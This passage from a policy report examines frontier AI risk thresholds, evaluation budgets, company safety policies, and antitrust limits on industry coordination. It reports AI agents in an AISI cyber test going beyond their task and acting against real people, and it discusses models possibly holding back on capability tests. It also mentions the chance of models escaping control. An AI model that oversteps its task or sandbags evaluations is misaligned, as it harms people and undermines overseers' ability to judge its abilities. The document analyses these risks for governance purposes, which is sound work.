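Two laboratories could apply the same rule to the same number of attempts and still get different results. OpenAI reported two completions in ten for GPT-5.5, while AISI reported three in ten. Chance could easily explain a gap that small, but so could differences in how the testers ran the model.

The computing budget a model is given during a test has a large effect on its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, mostly with budgets ten to a thousand times larger than usual. Scores rose substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. Newer models gained most, so a test with a small fixed budget understates progress more with each generation. The paper compares testing models on the usual budgets to testing a human expert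 under severe time pressure.

They recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets instead of as a single score. The results at low budgets indicate what a poorly funded attacker could do, and those at high budgets what a well-funded one could. By choosing a budget, the public body therefore also chooses which attackers to guard against. On The Last Ones, results improved by up to 59 per cent between 10 and 100 million tokens and were still rising, so a model that fails every attempt with 100 million might succeed with more. Attackers will also be able to afford larger budgets if computing gets cheaper, so the figure in the standard would need regular review.

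**The test setup** includes the model's tools, its access to the internet, its starting position in the network and any hints about whether it is succeeding. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues used, the model received a signal when it had completed the task but no feedback on its progress. Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start when it was tested. A standard needs a procedure for deciding whether a run with such an error counts.

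Testers sometimes have good reasons to change a test's setup. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the tests' design. A model without free internet access lacks some of a real attacker's tools, so its results may not be comparable with those from before August.

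The standard also has to specify **the version of the model** to be tested, because a company that tested only an early version could release a more dangerous model than the one it had assessed. An early version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a later one in six of ten. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, and AISI concluded that it was stronger. The difference on The Last Ones alone could be due to chance, since two batches of ten attempts by a single unchanged model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

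Governments have begun to run such tests together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the joint results of AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on a Chinese model. The results include 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show how much chance might have affected the scores.

### Why the method gives no number for biological weapons

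Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties instead of dollars, but they lacked observed data to put into it. Cybercrime leaves a record of attempts, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that attempts per year are close to zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of victims is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but no one can check their estimates against events.

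The existing tests also measure the wrong part of the problem. An attacker has to get through several stages, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a novice has a 50 per cent chance of working out what to do and a 1 in 1,000 chance of managing the practical work, which makes the overall chance 1 in 2,000. A model that supplied all the knowledge would raise that to 1 in 1,000, but could not raise it further without helping with the practical work.

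Most tests measure knowledge. Models score so high on one widely used set of written questions that it no longer distinguishes between them. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for human experts. Few accepted tests cover the stages that require laboratory skill or physical materials, although those stages currently limit what an attacker could do.

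Trials in which experts work with a model come closest to covering the whole process. When Anterola and colleagues wrote, however, only Anthropic was running them, and nobody else could repeat them. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the doubling that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

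Anterola and colleagues describe a threshold that companies cannot yet apply. Experts would estimate how much a model helps an attacker at each stage, but nobody has collected these estimates. A computer would then run many simulations to reflect the experts' uncertainty. A company would have to act if at least a tenth of the simulations showed, for example, that the model more than doubled an attacker's chance of success. The improvement would have to come from the practical stages.

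The doubling also doesn't follow from any limit on risk. The imaginary company could tolerate an elevenfold increase because its novices started with a chance of only one in a million. If they had started with one in 10,000, a doubling would have been far too much. So a common uplift figure needs an agreed starting chance, which is the part with the weakest evidence.

The practical barriers are not very reassuring. Anterola and colleagues describe how laboratory automation and AI design tools are lowering them. An attacker may also have several ways to get through a stage, so a calculation that considers only one will understate the danger.

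### Measuring the speed of AI progress instead

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a limit on the speed of progress that all three leading companies had implicitly accepted. They did not try to calculate harm, because nothing comparable has happened before and faster research could worsen almost every other risk from AI. They propose that a company reaches the threshold if its models improve at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

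They derived this from the companies' own wording. OpenAI's highest threshold refers to a fivefold speed-up over "several months", which they took to mean three. At that speed, a company makes fifteen months' worth of progress in three months, twelve more than normal. Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling, and a company that doubles its speed for a year also gains twelve extra months. Google DeepMind's wording gives no number, so it is compatible with either threshold.

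To measure progress, they use an index from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. In Anthropic's own published version of the index, the score of the company's best model rose from 145 in November 2025 to 161 in April 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared. That is 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, calculated from models released in 2024 and early 2025, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well short of five times.

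Outsiders can do this calculation from published scores without trusting a company's judgement, but the company could still delay a release to make progress look slower. The index also can't show whether progress sped up because of AI or because the company bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues think the cause may not matter much, since fast progress gives everyone less time to prepare for the other risks.

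The main weakness is the fivefold figure. The two companies' thresholds imply the same extra progress only if the doubling stops after a year. A company that stayed at double speed would soon gain far more than twelve months of extra progress without ever reaching five times the trend. When Anthropic declared its own threshold met in November 2026, at roughly double the earlier pace, the proposed common floor would have required nothing of it.

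A limit on total extra progress would avoid this. It could require action once a company has gained twelve months on the trend, however long that took. But both versions start from the companies' existing thresholds rather than from a public decision about acceptable risk. They are designed to find a level that all the companies could accept, which tends to favour the most lenient.

### What wears out a test

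Even a well-designed test stops being useful when models get too good at it. Anterola and colleagues wanted their key risk indicator to be relevant to real harm, confirmed by other researchers, and still difficult for the best models. They rejected a popular hacking benchmark because models already scored about 93 per cent on it, and chose The Last Ones instead.

By December 2026, AISI had moved on to a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title broke in on every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all eleven that it completed, after an unrelated technical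 fault stopped its twelfth.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts mean the true success rate in this setup is probably above 74 per cent. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show how often the public versions could break into a real company. It does show how quickly a test can become too easy. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their defences now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

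A range that a model completes every time can still show that the model has crossed a threshold, but not how far past it the model is. Regulators would need to know that to decide how strong the safeguards must be. Harder tests can restore some of that information. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, tested models on current commercial software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks but only 30 per cent of the medium ones, compared with 14 and 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

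Testers can also make an old test last longer by giving models fewer resources. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can manage. The limit lets AISI compare models over time but understates what they can do, which is acceptable for tracking a trend but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A standard may therefore need one test protocol for comparing models and another that gives them more resources for testing against the threshold.

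A law that named a particular test could be out of date within months, so the technical body that turns the limit into tests would also need to be responsible for replacing them. It could run the old and new tests on the same models before switching, so that a company couldn't benefit from the change.

Replacing a test does not help if the model recognises the new one and holds back. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than its predecessor in the biology trials, though they could not tell whether it did. A model that completes a 32-step attack must have the ability to do so, but one that fails may be hiding it, so failures are much weaker evidence than successes.

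The requirement of 59 failures assumes that the model tries each time. A model that holds back could fail all 59 attempts as easily as ten, so testers would have to check separately whether it was trying. They could, for instance, disguise some of the tasks as ordinary work and compare the model's scores on those with its scores on the rest.

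## Why one company finds it hard to keep a strict threshold alone

A company with a strict threshold pays for safeguards that its rivals can skip, and it releases models later than they do. It may lose customers, staff and investors to those rivals, while their models still endanger everyone. This is a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had shown restraint together.

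### Two companies, and a third that stays outside

In an example with invented numbers, two AI companies, A and B, each choose a strict or a lenient threshold. Points measure everything a company cares about, from profit to safety, and each company scores 8 if both are strict. A company that turns lenient gains 6 points by releasing models sooner and spending less on safeguards, while its rival loses 3 as customers leave. The lenient company's model also creates a danger that lowers both companies' scores by 4 points.

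| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A scores 8, B scores 8 | A scores 1, B scores 10 |
| **A is lenient** | A scores 10, B scores 1 | A scores 3, B scores 3 |

Whatever Company B does, Company A scores 2 points more with a lenient threshold. It scores 10 instead of 8 if B is strict, and 3 instead of 1 if B is lenient. B faces the same choice, so both choose lenient thresholds and score 3, although each would score 8 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

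A binding common floor removes the lenient option, so each company scores 8. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. A penalty has the same effect if it is larger than the 2 points a company gains by being lenient. With a fine of 3, a company facing a strict rival scores 7 if it is lenient and 8 if it is strict. Against a lenient rival, it scores 0 if it is lenient and 1 if it is strict. If the regulator catches only one breach in three, the fine must be larger than 6.

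Suppose that a third company, C, operates in a country where the floor doesn't apply, and chooses to be lenient. A and B keep to the floor and score 1 each, while C scores 10 and has no reason to adopt it. Whether A and B benefit from keeping to the floor depends on how the dangers combine. If every lenient model adds its own danger, A and B would score −4 each if both turned lenient too, so the floor is still worth keeping. But if an attacker needs only one unprotected model, C's is enough, and two more add little danger. A and B would then score 4 each if both gave up the floor. Each would also gain 6 points by breaking it alone, so a fine of 3 would no longer deter them.

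Both cases occur in AI. A terrorist looking for help with a weapon may need only one permissive model, whereas each additional careless developer makes accidents more likely.

Strictness can also bring rewards that the table leaves out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then almost always become more interested in the practice. If such advantages were worth more than 2 points, a company would do best to be strict whatever its rival did. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he accepts that commercial competition also discourages such practices. Recruits are probably more persuasive about practices that are easy to adopt than about safeguards that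 would delay a model by a year.

### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-documented case of a company giving up a strict promise for this reason. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels".

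Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, for models that could help novices make biological or chemical weapons, included better protection of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about the models that would need them.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and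 press the US government to act.

Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May, it stopped requiring Level 3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access to the weights. Eight days later, it introduced Level 3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk, because the main worry was large numbers of people getting past the filters. The argument is reasonable, but the company had again adjusted a requirement shortly before having to meet it.

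### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the whole of the earlier policy. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would "set the pace", and the more responsible ones could no longer do safety research. It wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

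The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table draws on the policy itself and on *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new versions for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Stop training and release if safeguards can't keep the risk acceptable | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
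| Current safeguards | Level 3 for models that need it | Keep Level 3 or something at least as strong |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for two levels beyond current models | Requirements for the next level only |
| Theft by governments | Stronger security at higher levels | A recommendation for the industry |
| Automated AI research | Show that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | A recommendation for the industry, at a higher threshold |
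| Reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals |

For models that help develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry than it promises to meet itself. It promises to apply its Level 3 protections to more kinds of request and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. Under its industry recommendation, developers should make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to get past the filters or steal the weights.

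Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, the kind that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

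In the example, this amounts to a promise by A to be strict if B is. Such promises can get companies out of a prisoner's dilemma, because B then knows that A will match its restraint. But the second promise requires strong evidence about *every* relevant competitor, so one lenient or secretive company would release Anthropic from it. If several companies made similar promises, each could wait for proof that the others had gone first.

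Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, but has not restored the general promise to stop. In April it clarified that it may pause in other situations too. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. A second April amendment gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a say in choosing outside reviewers, as well as the power to request a review. The May and July amendments revised the thresholds for new biological weapons and automated research. In July, Anthropic also narrowed access to fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, because some of the information was too sensitive to share more widely.

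### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, led the rewrite. He had been urging the change for about a year, and gave a long personal defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

Karnofsky argued first that Anthropic could not have met the old requirements in time. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require security against state-backed thieves once those thresholds were reached, and Karnofsky saw no way to do this without pausing development, perhaps for years. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had judged that the strongest level of protection for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

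The old policy also made it harder to assess models honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

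Later events give this second argument some support. In November, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, when doing so no longer forced it to stop. Nobody can know whether it would have said the same under the old rules. Removing the consequences is one way to address biased assessment. Another is to have an outside body decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The company could then keep the strict consequences without having to trigger them against its own interest.

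Karnofsky's third argument is that a company pausing alone would achieve little. Anthropic introduced its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, and despite an expensive laboratory trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that halted its work in this "grey zone" might persuade nobody and seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic said much the same when it announced the new policy. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would convince governments and rivals to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its public case.

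Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides want mutual restraint but fail to reach it. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Suppose B wants to catch up so badly that it scores only 2 points when both companies are strict. B then prefers that both be lenient, which gives it 3. A can't persuade B by promising to be strict in return, so only an imposed rule that B doesn't want can restrain it.

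If he is right about those companies, voluntary agreements will fail where they matter most. He doesn't name them or present evidence about their intentions, so outsiders can't easily judge the claim.

He prefers ambitious but achievable goals to the old requirements. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he runs faster when he aims for a personal best than when he aims for a world record. He admits that he can't be sure the new goals will motivate Anthropic as strongly as the threat of having to stop.

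### The charge of a broken promise

Many people had understood the old policy as binding. Karnofsky accepts that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and he objects to treating every loosening as dishonourable.

The exception in the old policy gives Anthropic only a partial defence. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic said in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it didn't use the exception. Using it would have obliged the company to acknowledge the danger publicly and lobby the government for action. Instead, Anthropic removed the promise before it became hard to keep. Karnofsky defends the timing by arguing that a change at the last possible moment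 would have encouraged other companies even more strongly to abandon their commitments.

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the new policy, but became more favourable as they studied it. They considered three courses open to Anthropic:

1. It could keep the promise and actually pause, at the price of falling behind.
2. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small.
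3. It could drop the promise and explain why.

They preferred the third because they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. They also noted that the company had not lowered any safeguard then in place.

They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. Anthropic will attract less if it publishes a report admitting a high risk and defending the release. Unlike Karnofsky, they think a pause could have been a credible signal that spurred others to act. They also worry that companies with frameworks modelled on Anthropic's will weaken their promises without adding its reports and public goals. If the problem is collective action, they argue, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation than it had by March 2026.

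The collective action argument may explain why a company won't promise to stop alone, but it doesn't justify trying to stay ahead, because a leading company also pressures its rivals. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" but thinks Anthropic's influence on other companies makes up for it.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on its own, so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is evidence against the view that competition always prevents a company from acting alone. But the pause is narrower than the old promise, which covered training as well as release, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. In the essay announcing the pause, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both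 infeasible and undesirable". How long the pause lasts, and whether rivals use it to overtake Anthropic, will test Karnofsky's prediction.

### Rules that let a company follow its rivals down

Several other companies' frameworks also take competitors' behaviour into account. A marginal-risk clause lets a company relax its safeguards if comparable models from other companies already pose the risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025 referred to this idea: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some references are vague. Amazon compares its models with "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include rival models.

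OpenAI's clause is among the most detailed. It applies when another developer releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if it

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

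Google DeepMind says in version 3.0 of its framework that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the industry adopts them widely, because they would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It also says it may adjust its security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. In an earlier version, the company had gone further and suggested that whether it followed its protocols at all might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

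This makes some sense. If a terrorist can already download an unprotected model, a filter on an equally capable one may inconvenience honest biologists without stopping any attacks. In the example of companies A, B and C, C's leniency made the restraint of A and B pointless for the same reason.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can tell when they are in that case. A company would have to establish that the rival model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Companies struggle to assess the capabilities of even their own models, and they don't publish all their safeguards. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to overrate its rival's model and underrate the rival's safeguards.

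For misuse, the reasoning also assumes that attackers know about the more permissive model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using two models together. Attackers may instead use whichever model is best known, or combine the strengths of several.

The reasoning is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second careless company puts a second set of users at risk. If each of two models has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

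### How small increases add up

Even accurate comparisons can lead to a bad result if each one starts from the last. Suppose the industry regards a 10 per cent increase in risk as negligible, and each new release may pose 10 per cent more risk than the one before it. After ten such releases the risk has grown by a factor of

1.1 × 1.1 × … × 1.1 (ten times) = 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

If the first company started at the imaginary company's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the tenth increase would take the risk to about 1 in 3,900. After 25 releases, the risk would be more than ten times the original limit, even though no company had exceeded its allowance of 10 per cent.

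Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the other developer limits both effects, but its safeguards could still weaken almost to the level of its most careless rival's, however low that is.

A fixed starting point prevents the gradual increase. If every company measured added risk against the tools available in 2021, as OpenAI does for its biological weapons threshold, the company making the tenth release would have to account for the whole 2.6-fold increase. A public limit on total risk would also prevent the gradual increase. Anthropic tries to do something similar through disclosure. When it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors, it must describe their models and safeguards in its risk report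 and say what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, though it may still release the model.

Companies may also have a selfish reason for caution. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company which recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. They compare this to the case of a worker who develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though no single mine could have prevented the disease.

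### Why the companies can't simply agree to be strict

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma could sign a contract to keep a strict threshold. But the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to release models later could look like a cartel's agreement to produce less, even if the companies' motive was safety.

Amodei raised this problem in September 2026, when he called on companies to slow down. He wanted the US government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver so they could discuss safety and coordinate their pace. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that the companies had nobody in Europe to ask for such a waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the call and said his company would not wait for a waiver. By mid-September, OpenAI had been working with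 Anthropic and Google for several weeks, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and arguing that this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) found that the complaint relied on the companies' public statements and included both Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply.

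The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies made an agreement, because rivals may lawfully reach the same conclusion separately. Public statements of support for a slowdown are weak evidence of an agreement. But the suit may still make company lawyers more nervous about the conversations that a common threshold would require. And if a company admits it needs permission to coordinate, then coordinates without it, its opponents can quote the admission.

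Opponents of a waiver fear that the companies would use it to protect their market position. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks until the government takes the lead. The danger is real, because a few large companies that set a standard together could choose one that their smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

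The companies may not need an antitrust waiver for much of the work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. The legal risk probably depends on what the companies agree to do. If they adopt a common test for hacking ability, each can still release whatever it likes. An agreement to withhold every model that fails the test is harder to defend because it restricts what customers can buy, but it is also the agreement that would resolve the companies' dilemma.

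Regulators could tell companies in advance which discussions are legally safe, without giving them general permission to coordinate. This guidance would help companies that want to be strict together, but it would not pressure a company that prefers not to join them. A law that sets a common minimum standard could bind that company too, if it operates in the law's jurisdiction, and the companies would not need an agreement among themselves.

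## Voluntary standards: what companies have agreed and whether they keep to it

Companies run less legal risk when they agree on wording, tests and procedures than when they agree to withhold a product. They have made the first kind of agreement through an industry body and, since 2023, in several sets of promises to governments. None of these agreements sets a common limit on how much risk a company may take.

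### How the Frontier Model Forum makes a standard

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, less than a week after seven companies made safety promises to the Biden White House. According to IAPP's *After White House announcement top tech companies form AI partnership*, the founders wanted to use their technical expertise to develop evaluations, benchmarks, best practices and standards. Amazon and Meta joined later. By June 2025 all six members had published a safety framework.

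The Forum starts by comparing the frameworks that its members have each written, and discusses them with the members and with specialists from universities, government and the rest of industry. If the wordings are close enough, it publishes an issue brief, a short paper that sets out the shared position. Its longer technical reports explain how companies carry out one part of their frameworks, what early adopters have learned, and where practice is still unsettled.

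Standards made this way are realistic, because at least some companies already follow them. But they are unlikely to be stricter than what the members have already accepted.

By June 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum broadly agreed on which dangers belong in a framework, according to its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The model must make the danger worse than existing tools do, the harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible route to that harm, and the harm could be sudden or irreversible. Every member covered at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously.

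The report distinguishes two decisions that companies often treat as one. An "enabling capability threshold" is an ordinary capability threshold, while an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" is used to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough to go ahead. A company's risk tolerance matters most in the second decision, but the Forum, the companies' own industry body, found no agreement there on what to measure risk against. It said that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable "requires inclusive public discourse".

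### What the biosafety threshold fixes and what it leaves open

The Frontier Model Forum has come closest to a common threshold for biological weapons. Its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (12 May 2025) reported that all six members used slight variations on the same one. A model reaches this threshold if, compared with other available resources, it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat.

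This establishes that companies should at least worry about beginners. It also establishes that help counts at any stage, from getting materials to releasing the agent, but only if it adds to what is already available, so a model that repeats what is in a textbook doesn't qualify.

Once the threshold is reached, the company should assess the risk further or add safeguards, but it doesn't have to stop. The Forum reasons that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials.

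The table shows how the members worded their thresholds for less skilled attackers in May 2025, as the Forum summarised them.

| Company | Attacker | Amount of help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material" uplift, enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, funding and up to a year | Enough to "significantly assist" them | Online resources of 2023 |
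| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Enough to "significantly assist" them and substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex biological work | Existing public resources |
| Microsoft, Critical level | Someone with little skill | "Significantly lowers the barriers" | Not stated |
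| OpenAI, High level | Novices with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful" assistance | Tools available in 2021 |

Words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave each company to decide how much help is too much. The Forum acknowledged this and suggested that the industry might later agree on a definition.

The last column matters just as much. In the imaginary company's laboratory exercise, 12 per cent of the volunteers succeeded with only the internet and 30 per cent succeeded with the new model. Suppose a third group had used a rival's model that anyone can already buy, and 24 per cent had succeeded. The new model makes success 2.5 times as likely as it is with the internet alone, but only 1.25 times as likely as it is with the rival's model. If the company acts when success becomes twice as likely, it needs new safeguards under the first comparison but not the second.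 The Forum's threshold allows either comparison.

The Forum saw a case for both. A fixed year keeps small increases in risk from adding up, but it may become a poor guide as the world changes, and a company that sticks to it could fall behind less careful rivals. The Forum left the question open, and its members still use different starting points.

The brief gives more practical guidance on evidence. It suggests testing whether a model can

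- reason like an expert about ideas for a biological threat;
- help someone acquire materials and equipment;
- help with design, for instance by finding out why a laboratory procedure failed;
- help with releasing the agent;
- carry out biological research on its own.

A company should run several kinds of test and judge the results together, because one test is unlikely to be conclusive. But the Forum could not say which combination of results is enough, so two companies could get identical results on all five tasks, reach opposite conclusions, and both be following current best practice.

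The brief also fully covers only one kind of attacker. Several members had thresholds for models that help trained scientists create new weapons, but the Forum found that all members agreed only on measuring how much a model helps people with little skill.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed a short document about how the companies should check their models. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document is called both the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

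Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
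3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and to make sure that problems get fixed.

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. Their internal auditors report directly to the board, which makes it harder for managers to hide bad news.

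The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the four layers into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it.

The original text had no dates. On 3 December, the government's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, agreed deadlines with the companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment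 on the board committee is weaker, since each company only "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the audits. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

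### Whether the accord sets a threshold

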